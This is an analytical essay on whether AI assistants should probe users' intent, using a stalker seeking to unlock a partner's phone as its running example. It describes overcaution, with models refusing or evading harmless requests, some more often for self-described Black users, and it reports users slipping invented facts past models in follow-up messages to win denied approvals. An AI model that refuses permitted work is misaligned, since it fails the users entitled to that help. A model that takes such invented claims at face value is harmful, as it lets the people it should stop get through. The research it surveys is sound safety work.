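AI tools make plausible explanations even easier to produce. The clearest evidence comes from job applications on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for small projects. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely each application for a coding job matched the advertisement. Before language models became common, a noticeably better match (one standard deviation) improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Employers had good reason to value tailored applications, because writing one took effort and more able workers found it easier. After the models arrived, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the job.

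Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the earlier market to estimate what would happen if written applications carried no information. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, so the people who lose most when a signal disappears are those who used to send it truthfully.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and experienced employers reacted most. Employers turned instead to workers' past jobs on the site, which are much harder to fake.

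The comparison with freelancers' cover letters is closest when an assistant asks for a detailed account of a project and treats fluency as a sign of good faith. It is weaker for a stalker's reply about a phone, which is shorter and has a different purpose. Glazer and Rubinstein's method also depends on cheats finding it hard to give consistent answers, which AI tools are good at producing. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a test publisher's guide, warns that methods developed to spot human faking may not work on answers written with AI. The same tools could help some harmless people, such as those who write clumsily in a second language, explain themselves better. The assistant would then turn fewer of them away by mistake, but a fluent answer wouldn't be any better as evidence of good intent.

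### What the question reveals and what the reply reveals

A question that tests a user's intent can reveal which fact affects the assistant's help, and the assistant's reply to the user's answer can reveal whether that answer was acceptable. Someone who writes only "how do I get into this phone?" may not realise that ownership affects the help they get until the assistant asks whose phone it is. If they say it is their partner's and the assistant becomes less helpful, they can guess which answer would have got them more help.

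A developer can allow either kind of leakage without the other.

| | Help depends on what the user says | Help is the same whatever the user says |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks | The user can learn which fact matters and which answer works | The user learns which fact interests the assistant but gains nothing by lying |
| Assistant doesn't ask | The user can learn what works by rewording the request | The user learns nothing about how to get more help |

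OpenAI's example about the mayor's phone number belongs in the top right of the table, and the Gemini user who claimed to be in a contest belongs in the bottom left.

A disclosed probe reveals more at the start. "If it belongs to someone else, there is less I can help with" gives away the accepted answer before the user has tried anything. An undisclosed probe hides that answer, but only for about one exchange if the question has just two likely answers. Concealment therefore helps only against people who get one try or don't think to try again. A later section describes experiments on interviewing that measured how much people infer from a question.

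An open question such as "What happened with the phone?" reveals less about which answers the assistant will accept, because it doesn't mention ownership. The general notice suggested earlier, that answers may affect how much the assistant can help, reveals almost nothing about this. The effect of an answer is harder to hide. The assistant could give less help without saying so, which would slow the stalker's learning but also mislead honest users such as the executor.

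A question can leak information about how to cause harm, as well as how to get past the assistant. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea increases the risk even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do damage may not know which of many possible methods are promising, so anything that narrows the search helps them.

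Suppose a user asks about twelve steps in a laboratory procedure. The assistant explains eleven without comment, but at the other one it asks what the project is for. Asking marks that step as the important one, even if the user answers poorly and gets no help with it. A refusal would do the same. Evasive wording may not solve the problem. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. Some sellers and regulators keep lists of hazards secret for similar reasons.

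The assistant could ask about the purpose of the whole project before any particular step comes up. This would hide what it considers dangerous, but it would also mean questioning many people whose projects never reach a dangerous step. The hazard hardly exists in the phone case, since everyone already knows that the point is to get past the passcode. It also matters less with experts, who know which steps are difficult. Bostrom classifies such hazards but does not estimate how common or serious they are, so his account is a reason to be careful about where a question appears, not evidence that questions have caused harm.

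### Whether hiding the criteria helps

Research on strategic classification, the study of decision rules that people try to game, suggests that keeping criteria secret often protects a question from leakage less than a developer might hope. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its results.

Secrecy can even make decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a bank that hides its rule for approving loans, so applicants have to guess it from their friends' results. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when the rule is hidden minus its error rate when the rule is public. This difference can be large even if applicants guess almost correctly. Many of them will do just enough to meet the standard they expect, so if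 they guess slightly too low, they will all be rejected, including those who would have repaid the loan. In experiments with data on real loan requests, secrecy most hurt people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work on how unequal access to such examples leads to unfair results between groups. In the locked-phone case, an experienced chatbot user would know to mention the hospital, while an occasional user would not.

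Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a series of decisions in which the current rule is hidden, as when a university publishes last year's admission cutoff but not this year's. Applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules. In the worst case, the university makes many more mistakes than if it had published the current rule, and the increase is larger when many different kinds of applicant can make themselves look the same. This mathematical result doesn't predict how many mistakes a typical university or chatbot would make.

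These results don't justify the phone question, because they compare hidden and public versions of rules that account for gaming, and no rule based on "it's mine" can account for people who simply say it. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where hiding the rule reduced errors. Secrecy has some value in the invented example, where it stops 8 harmful people instead of 1.

Publishing the criterion could also help harmless people, which the argument for secrecy overlooks. If the assistant explained why ownership mattered, perhaps 99% of harmless people would give an acceptable answer instead of 95%, and it would turn away about 10 of them instead of 49. If 19 of the 20 harmful people still passed, the question would be nearly useless as a safeguard, but it would do much less damage.

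### Criteria that can safely be public

A criterion can be public and still be useful if meeting it dishonestly takes more money or effort than the help is worth. Hardt and colleagues use the example of school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might select students by the number of books they have at home. Once parents knew this, they could buy books that nobody reads. In the model, they do so only if the books cost less than admission is worth to them. A school that can estimate this cost can therefore publish a rule that isn't worth gaming, for instance by requiring more books than an unsuitable family would buy. But some suitable families then have to buy extra books too.

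Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a review, but removing its link to malicious software defeats the purpose of posting it. The method classified reviews more accurately than a standard one, even when the researchers had misjudged how hard it was for spammers to change their reviews and the spammers did little to avoid detection.

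Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, reached a similar conclusion about hiring. If a trait is very hard to fake, or if good workers can acquire it more easily than bad workers do, publishing it leaves the employer at least as well off as hiding it. Publishing can help even when the employer also relies on a trait that anyone can fake with almost no effort, because weak applicants copy that trait and strong ones respond by putting more effort into something that makes them better at the job, such as training. This argument applies poorly to the phone example, because an honest owner has no equivalent of training to invest in. The workers in the model were also often worse off, because they had to make the extra effort.

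For the phone, requiring the password to the owner's Apple Account is a better test than accepting a claim of ownership. A stalker who reads about the requirement still doesn't have the password. A test is useful when it is harder for harmful people to pass than for harmless ones, so a passport check does little here, because a jealous husband can pass it as easily as an owner can.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of the harmless people can supply some proof of ownership and 10% of the harmful ones can. The assistant would stop 18 of the 20 harmful people, and only 0.2% of those it helped would mean harm. Publishing the requirement would hardly change these figures, because knowing what proof is required doesn't give someone that proof. But the assistant would turn away 98 harmless people, twice as many as with the simple question, including owners who have forgotten both the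 passcode and the password.

Checking claims also takes time and money, and the results can be unreliable. *Verification Required* (2026) models this as a game between two AI agents, in which one sends claims and the other decides which are worth checking with tools. Depending on the time and money required and on each agent's goals, honest and dishonest senders may send different messages, the same message, or something in between. An assistant facing a similar choice could ask for proof only when a mistake would be serious.

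No criterion is hard for everyone to meet. A state-sponsored group may be willing to pay for credentials that would deter a casual attacker, because the help is worth more to it. When someone is stalking their partner, the proof may take no effort to obtain. A partner who has watched the owner type her password already knows it, and could meet the published requirement as easily as she could.

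## Benchmark experiments on asking and on stated purposes

The calculations for the locked phone used invented numbers and assumed an assistant that weighs replies correctly. Real models may ask at the wrong moments or believe whatever users tell them. Researchers have tested for some of these problems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests given to many models and scored the same way.

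### Telling models to ask

Companies that build on a language model can steer it with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether such instructions help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing or clarifying. They wrote each family at three levels of detail and tested them on 13 models. The most detailed clarifying prompts told the model to ask one question if a request was ambiguous in a way that affected safety, to answer if it was clearly safe, and to refuse if it was clearly harmful. This is close to telling the model to use intent probes.

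Refusal rates alone can't show whether a prompt helped. A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, which starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The formulas are:

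d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discriminability, d′, measures how differently the model treats harmful and harmless requests, and is 0 if the model refuses both equally often. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall bias against refusing, so a lower value means more refusals.

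Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its d′ is 2.56 and its c is 0. A stricter prompt then raises those rates to 95% and 18%. The model's d′ is still 2.56, so it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but its c has fallen to about −0.4 because it refuses more of both kinds.

Most of the prompts had this kind of effect. The average criterion was 0.55 under prompts to answer and 0.30 under prompts to refuse, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse but did not reliably improve d′. The choice of model affected d′ much more, with averages ranging from 0.98 for one of the DeepSeek models to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

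The clarifying prompts did make models ask more, with clarification making up 47.4% of responses under those prompts and 32.3% under the other families. But average d′ was slightly lower under the clarifying prompts (2.28) than under prompts to answer (2.46). If c were at the study's average of about 0.43 in both cases, models would refuse roughly 76% of harmful requests instead of 79%, and 6% of harmless ones instead of 5%. The direction of such differences also varied between models. On these figures, telling a model to ask questions did not make it better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

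### What the comparison leaves out

That result depends on how Gupta and Tanwisuth count clarifying questions. They count only an explicit refusal as a refusal. If a model responds to a harmful request by asking what the user is trying to do, they record a miss, just as they would if it had supplied the instructions.

This could explain the whole difference. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.49. If it replaces ten of the 80 refusals with questions, d′ falls to 2.17, even though asking those questions gives nobody any dangerous information. That is nearly twice the fall in the study. Questions can also raise d′, because replacing a mistaken refusal of a harmless request with a question removes a false alarm. The averages don't show which effect was larger.

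Replies that mix a refusal with a question make the problem worse. The labelling rules put clarification ahead of refusal, so "I can't help with that, but what are you trying to do?" counts as clarification, which is a miss if the request was harmful. Safe completions also count as misses, which puts models trained to give them at a disadvantage.

The experiment also doesn't simulate the user's reply, so it can't show whether an answer would have helped the model decide. The analysis labels each request as safe or unsafe in advance, so it can't account for requests like the passcode question, where the right response depends on who sent it and asking is most likely to help.

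The figures for clarification and discriminability (d′) also come from different sets of tasks. About three quarters of the 3,370 test items concern conflicting instructions, such as a document that contains orders to the model. These items count towards the rise in clarification but not towards d′, which is calculated from 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe. A model could therefore have asked many more questions about conflicting instructions while hardly changing how it handled unsafe requests.

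The three most capable commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested on far fewer requests, 28 to 30 each. The set common to all 13 models contained only eight unsafe requests, so one unusual request could change a model's hit rate by about an eighth. The finding about prompts held when Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis without the commercial models, but those three models' scores are too uncertain to rank them.

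Most of the labels came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test. It labeled each response without seeing the request. One person checked 105 responses from the commercial models and agreed with the automated label on 72 of them. The automated label matched on 14 of the 15 responses that the person labeled as clarification, but on only 5 of the 27 labeled as safe help. Nobody checked responses from the ten other models, which supplied most of the data.

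### Is a question a refusal?

Other researchers count clarifying questions differently. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring guide from 2024, counts any reply without specific, helpful information as a refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses that guide to calculate refusal rates. Under the guide's wording, a reply that only asked "Is the phone yours?" would be a refusal.

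*INSEP* (2026), which tests a defence against removing a model's tendency to refuse, scores replies on two measures. The first is whether the reply declines to help. The second is whether it attempts a direct answer, and here requests for clarification are grouped with vague replies and hedging. A clarifying question can therefore count as "not a refusal" on the first measure and still count against the model on the second.

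Gupta and Tanwisuth define a clarifying question as the correct response when the user's intent is ambiguous, but when calculating d′ they count such a question as a miss if the request is labelled harmful.

An assistant that often asks whose phone it is could thus look overcautious on one benchmark and careless on another. Developers who train a model to do well on such tests may also change how often it asks questions without intending to. A fairer test would include the user's reply and score what the assistant does next. Asking a question before giving the right help adds one exchange, which is a much smaller failure than a refusal, but asking one before giving dangerous help only delays the harm.

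### What an explanation unlocks

Zheng and colleagues' *Useless but Safe?* introduced CarryOnBench, a benchmark that follows the conversation past the first reply. It extends 398 harmless requests that sound harmful into 5,970 simulated conversations. In two thirds of these, the user explains the innocent purpose at least once. In the rest, the user only objects, rewords the request or says things like "I see, okay."

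In one case a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then adds that they are taking a marketing course. Usefulness is again the share of the information an innocent user would need that the model provides, now counted over the whole conversation. A second automated judge rates each reply for harm from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful. Five of the 14 models illustrate the results.

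| Model | Useful information in the first reply | After a conversation without an explanation | After a conversation with an explanation | Conversations with a harmful reply: at the first reply, then by the end with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9%, then 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3%, then 22.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 15.3% | 52.5% | 5.6%, then 28.9% |
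| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 18.1%, then 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4%, then 65.0% |

Every model became much more useful once users explained themselves. Thirteen of the 14 gave more information over the conversation than when the first message stated the purpose, although the conversation also gave them several chances to supply it. The rise in harmful replies varied far more between models, from 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. So a developer can apparently make a model responsive to explanations without making it equally willing to give dangerous detail.

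The explanations accounted for only part of the extra harm. Zheng and colleagues score a conversation by its most harmful reply, so a longer conversation has more chances to score badly whatever the user says. Qwen3-Next-80B's average harm score rose from 1.5 to 3.9 with explanations and to 3.3 without them. GPT-5.4's rose from 1.4 to 2.7 with explanations and to 2.1 without them. Comparing conversations with and without explanations is therefore a better way to measure the effect of explanations than comparing conversations with the first reply.

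An initial refusal gave little lasting protection. When users explained a purpose, the average harm score ended between 3.0 and 3.3, whether the conversation began with a flat refusal or a fairly full answer. A developer who tested only first replies would overestimate how much protection a strict model provides.

How users responded to a refusal also affected the next reply. When they explained their purpose, the reply was about 16 percentage points more useful than the model's average. Asking again with the purpose built into the request helped almost as much but raised the harm score by more than twice as much. Users who complained or just reworded the request got replies about 7 points less useful than average, with no gain in safety. This is an argument for asking a question such as "What is this for?", because an annoyed user may not realise that a sentence about a marketing course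 would help.

The users in CarryOnBench volunteer their purpose, and it is always true, because Zheng and colleagues took it from scenarios that human annotators had already judged safe. The benchmark therefore measures what a model reveals after a user states a purpose, but it can't measure whether the model recognises a lie. A real impersonator could type the same sentence about the same marketing course and get the same answer. The harm scores are most informative as an estimate of what a liar could obtain with a good explanation.

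### When users lie

A proper test of intent probes would let the model choose its own questions and have some simulated users lie in reply. No such benchmark appears to have come out by early December 2026, though researchers have built parts of one. *When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, in which the model questions a simulated user. But that user is instructed to seek a correct answer and to reveal what they know when asked, so they have no reason to deceive.

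The closest study of lying comes from customer service. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested models that approve or deny requests such as refunds and insurance claims. Each model received written criteria, a verified fact sheet and a customer note labeled as unverified. In 130 cases, the fact sheet showed that one required item was missing, so the right decision was to deny. The simulated customer then invented a fact to fill the gap. In one case, the customer falsely claimed to have attached a receipt for a broken stand mixer.

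Yao and colleagues either added an invented fact to the original request or sent it in the same words as a separate message, after a scripted reply that read only "Noted." The separate message won more approvals in six of seven combinations of model and reasoning setting, by as much as 43 percentage points. A repeat of the experiment confirmed the difference in four of the seven. Invented facts often won approval, but emotional appeals, threats and arguments without new facts had little effect.

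This is a problem for intent probes, because an assistant that asks whose phone it is invites such a separate message. Yao and colleagues also tried a scripted reply that promised to consider any additional information. After that reply, customers' false claims succeeded at least as often as after an outright denial. Instructing the model to treat everything the customer writes as unverified greatly reduced false approvals after a denial in three of the four model families. After the promise, however, one model with this instruction still approved 45% of the false claims. The scripted reply was not a question, so this is only indirect evidence about intent probes, but a question surely encourages a model to use the answer at least as much as a promise to consider it does.

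The most capable model in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol, approved none of the requests that it should have denied. This suggests that stronger models can resist this trick, although Yao and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol only once per case and had used it to help select the cases. Stronger models may not be able to resist it in an ordinary chat. GPT-6.1 Sol could ignore the customer's story because the fact sheet contained what it needed to decide. An assistant asked about a locked phone has no fact sheet, and it would have no reason to ask who owns the phone if it ignored every claim of ownership.

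### Who the user appears to be

Models may also respond to details about users that have nothing to do with their purpose. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reported that a model's guardrails respond to who the user appears to be. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises earlier work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 withheld information more often and answered less accurately when a short biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

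Haq and Saldías tested two newer but fairly small models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. They asked each model for one-sentence completions of 2,219 phrases from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts first stated that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the self-described Black user than the White one, though the prompts differed by only one word. Qwen refused nobody, so not all models have this problem.

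Of the 1,743 replies from Gemma that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 were refusals on policy grounds. The other 97.8% were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt when it was already complete. A benchmark that didn't count requests for clarification as refusals might have missed nearly all of the difference between users. Haq and Saldías count evasions because they make some users do extra work to get the same sentence.

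Refusals almost disappeared when prompts signalled identity through dialect instead of stating it. The models appear to have reacted to the explicit label, although the researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves, and real speakers may write quite differently. The study shows that a model can ask one group more needless questions than another. If an assistant used such questions to test intent, the same pattern would make some people explain themselves more often than others. None of the requests sought anything dangerous, so the study doesn't show that Gemma treated Black users as if they might be planning harm.

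Identity words can trigger a refusal even when the user hasn't requested anything. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, given the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", declined to respond because its answer might seem discriminatory. Other studies, including *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), look at the group a request is about rather than who is asking. A developer would need to test for both, since a model could treat all users alike and still refuse more requests about some groups than others.

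A developer can check an intent probe for this kind of unfairness more easily than for accuracy, because the check doesn't require knowing which real users are lying. The developer can send the passcode question with different names or biographies and count how often the assistant asks whose phone it is.

### Answering without knowing the purpose

Safe completions avoid many of these difficulties because the assistant decides what it can safely tell anyone who might have sent the request. Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The category for unclear intent included requests for ways to regain access to an account, which its owner or a hacker might send.

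GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on these dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe replies were also more helpful. In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones, apart from a small decline on requests about illegal activity. The controlled result is better evidence that the training itself helped, because GPT-5 Thinking was a stronger model in general.

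The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts connected with dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. If the assistant fails to recognise a dangerous user, that user therefore gains less from its reply.

Most of these scores came from OpenAI's automated graders, but outside reviewers who had not seen the company's policy reached similar conclusions when they compared replies to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) similarly found that users preferred partial help to other forms of refusal.

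Yuan and colleagues did not compare safe completion with asking a question. They trained the model to respond in one of three ways: answer fully, give safe general guidance, or refuse and suggest an alternative. The graders scored each reply by itself, so a question could get no credit for the better answer it might have led to. The results show that safe completion works better than a choice between complying and refusing, but not whether one good question would have helped an honest account owner more.

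The method still considers intent. A user who announces a harmful plan is refused even general information, as in OpenAI's bomb example. If the user doesn't mention the plan, they can still get that information, but the policy is supposed to limit it to what would be safe for anyone to have.

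## Studies of how users react to being questioned, refused or watched

An assistant that gives everyone the same safe completion doesn't need to know who is asking, but people who wanted more may still resent it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, the closest study of their reactions, 480 people in the United States made harmless-sounding requests to chatbots while acting out a motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to rework them into jokes that could offend certain groups.

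Each participant evaluated eight replies, 3,840 in total. Some answered the request in full. The others refused it in one of four ways: flatly, with a reason, with an offer of safer information on a related subject, or through "partial compliance", which discussed the subject in general terms without any detail the user could act on.

Participants liked full answers best, whichever motive they were acting out. Partial compliance was the least damaging kind of refusal, lowering ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Motive alone made almost no difference to the ratings. The best predictor of a good rating was how well the reply matched what the participant expected. However, participants judged both the reply and the match after reading it, so people who disliked a reply may have decided only then that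 they had expected something better.

The researchers conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. That is sound advice for keeping users happy, but the study didn't measure whether it keeps anyone safe. The study also found that people acting out a malicious motive reacted worse to a refusal than people acting out a harmless one. However, developers needn't worry much about annoying users who mean harm, and these participants were only pretending, so they lost nothing when they were refused.

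The success of partial compliance is also only partly reassuring, because the researchers designed the replies to seem cooperative. The replies were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything had been left out. Participants still found them more transparent than flat refusals, which were open about withholding help. Participants rated each reply straight after reading it, so the study didn't measure how they would have felt on learning what had been withheld. The executor might also be pleased with a friendly, general answer about locked phones until he reset the phone and lost the photographs.

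An assistant would avoid this problem if it admitted that its safe completion was incomplete, but that reply might be less popular. The study didn't test this. It also didn't test clarifying questions, so it can't show whether people would prefer "Is the phone yours?" to a vague answer or a refusal.

### When people like being asked

*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that clarifying questions from search engines were more useful when they were long, positive in tone, subjective, and focused on a particular aspect of the search. The study counted a question as useful if it led to higher satisfaction, which doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. A warm, detailed question that tests a user's intent could therefore count as useful whatever the assistant did with the reply.

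People also seem willing to answer questions whose point they can see. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a study of online discussions. Most clarifying questions in them were about which of several things the original poster meant, and posters were very likely to answer these questions. "Is it your own phone or a relative's?" looks like this kind of question, so most users would probably answer it without wondering why the assistant had asked.

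*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which good clarifying questions encouraged people to explore a subject and improved their searches, while poor ones hindered them. Another study it cites found that clarifying questions can increase trust in a conversational system but also require more mental effort.

A poor question does less harm if the user can ignore it. A search engine can show a question beside its results, and anyone who finds it silly can scroll past. A voice assistant has to either ask or answer. A chatbot testing someone's intent is in much the same position, because giving the full answer first would defeat the purpose of the test. The user therefore has to deal with the question before getting any help.

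Pretext questions are especially likely to seem pointless. A user who replies that her late aunt set the passcode gets the same reset steps as everyone else, and may reasonably wonder what the question was for.

### Answering a question can make people less careful

Even good questions can have an unwelcome effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing earbuds or finding a flat. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement.

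In one task, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, and respect their answer, but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the recommendation with their instructions, which stayed on the screen.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
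| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Participants who had answered the questions asked for fewer changes to suit their taste, presumably because the recommendations already suited them better. But they also felt less need to double-check. They were most likely to accept a mistake when it concerned something the assistant had asked about, and accepted 60% of those replies, compared with 43% when the mistake concerned something else. The researchers suspect that people regarded a subject as settled once they had discussed it, although a recommendation that matched their stated preference may also have looked more convincing.

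The two groups gave similar answers to three standard questions about their general trust in the assistant, even though 81% of those who had answered clarifying questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final reply more. People can evidently rely more on a particular answer without thinking better of the assistant that produced it. A developer that measured only trust would miss the change in behaviour.

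These questions were also close to the best an assistant could ask. An AI model drafted three candidates for each decision, and two researchers picked the most useful one. Participants rated the questions nearly 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and few found them a burden. None of the questions was sensitive, and the assistant used the answers only as participants would have expected.

If the same thing happens with intent probes, a shortened answer becomes more dangerous. An executor who has explained his situation has more reason to think the answer is tailored to it, and so less reason to look elsewhere before resetting the phone.

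### Reactions to being distrusted

Some users will recognise a question about ownership as a check on their honesty. Economists have studied how people react to a similar signal. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) reports an experiment in which one player, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give up to benefit another player, the principal. Each point given up was worth two to the principal. Before the agent decided, the principal could either set a minimum contribution or leave the choice free.

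Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, although a minimum should help the principal if it only stops selfish agents from giving nothing. When principals could impose a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of about 17.5 points if it was imposed and 23 if it was not. With a minimum of 20 points, the averages were about 25 and 27, so principals gained nothing on average by imposing even the higher minimum. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

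Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, later repeated the versions of the first experiment with low and medium minimums three times, with 364 students in total. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones, and the hidden costs they found were mostly small. The first experiment is therefore not a sound basis for predicting that users will turn against an assistant that checks on them.

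The experiment also differs from a chat in that a minimum contribution takes away some of the agent's choices, while a question leaves the phone owner free to say anything. She would most likely retaliate by replying curtly or switching to another chatbot. The agent in the experiment also always knows about the control, so the results bear on probes that users are told about or detect. A probe that nobody notices can cause resentment only if someone later finds out about it.

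Users can also become suspicious when a chatbot is friendly instead of helpful. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reports interviews in which one user described feeling manipulated by a chatbot that acknowledged their frustration but didn't address its cause. An assistant could easily give the same impression if it sympathises with an owner locked out of their phone, asks whose phone it is and then offers very little help. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that tact works better alongside help than in place of it.

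### Telling people what happens to their answers

Librarians learn to explain why they are asking before they ask about a reader's purpose. The closest evidence on whether this openness matters to chatbot users is *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations were shared with a third party. The scenarios differed in who received the conversations, why they received them, and whether the user had consented to the collection, knew about it but hadn't agreed, or didn't know about it.

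Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them. Keeping users uninformed lowered appropriateness ratings by about 4 points compared with asking for consent in advance, and raised concern by more than 2 points. Informing users without asking permission produced about the same ratings as asking. The purpose made no detectable difference, even when it was fighting terrorism.

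This finding supports giving users the short notice suggested earlier, that their answers may affect how much the assistant can help. It also suggests that users may not forgive an undisclosed use of their answers when they learn that it served public safety. But telling people had a small effect, 4 points out of 100, and they disliked the sharing in general, rating its appropriateness at only 38 on average.

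The scenarios were also hypothetical, and they all involved sending conversations to someone else. Users might mind much less if their answers stayed within the conversation.

None of these studies compared disclosed probes with undisclosed ones. Tran and colleagues varied what users knew but didn't have a chatbot question them, while the assistant in *Is That Clear?* asked everyone about their preferences for the same reason, which it didn't hide. A direct comparison would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give each person a request and a background story, with some stories providing a reason to lie. The assistant would then ask everyone whose phone it is, but tell only half of them that the answer affects how much it will help.

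Researchers could then compare how many honest people gave enough information to get proper help, how many liars got through, and how much each group trusted the assistant. Afterwards they could tell the people given the undisclosed probe what it was for, and measure their trust again. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, used a similar debriefing. Its researchers told participants that one of their chat partners had been an AI built to win their trust, and asked whether knowing this would have changed their responses.

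The second measurement of trust matters because a developer can't count on keeping its methods secret. A probe that users like at the time could still do harm if they feel cheated once they learn its purpose. Some might not mind, while others might stop using the assistant for anything personal, so the experiment would need to follow people for more than a few minutes.

### Trusting the answers but not the company

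Researchers who survey chatbot users often ask about "trust", but some users trust an assistant's answers without trusting the company that runs it, and some tell it their secrets without feeling sure of either.

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults for *Large Language Models in the UK*. They found that between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of what chatbots told them about subjects such as health, law and public services. The figure was 38% for advice on personal relationships.

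Many people are less comfortable with what the companies do with their conversations. In the survey for DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), 58% of nearly 2,000 American adults disliked the idea of companies using their chats to train AI. DuckDuckGo, a search company, benefits from such unease because it promotes its chatbot service as more private. But Tran and colleagues, who don't sell a chatbot, also found that ChatGPT users generally doubted that their conversations would stay private.

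People confide in chatbots anyway. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. Nearly half the users in Tran and colleagues' study had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

This openness doesn't show that users consent to being assessed. Only 25% of the people in DuckDuckGo's survey knew that courts or the police can demand chat records. Someone who answers a question about a spouse's phone may trust the company, may have decided that the help is worth the risk, or may not know there is a risk, and the answer looks the same in each case.

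The distinction also matters for judging the damage if users discover an undisclosed probe. They might still believe the assistant's instructions for resetting a phone but become more guarded about why they need them. Researchers who asked only about accuracy would then report that users still trusted the assistant, although it was getting less of the information that intent probes depend on.

### Reports to the police and questions people don't ask

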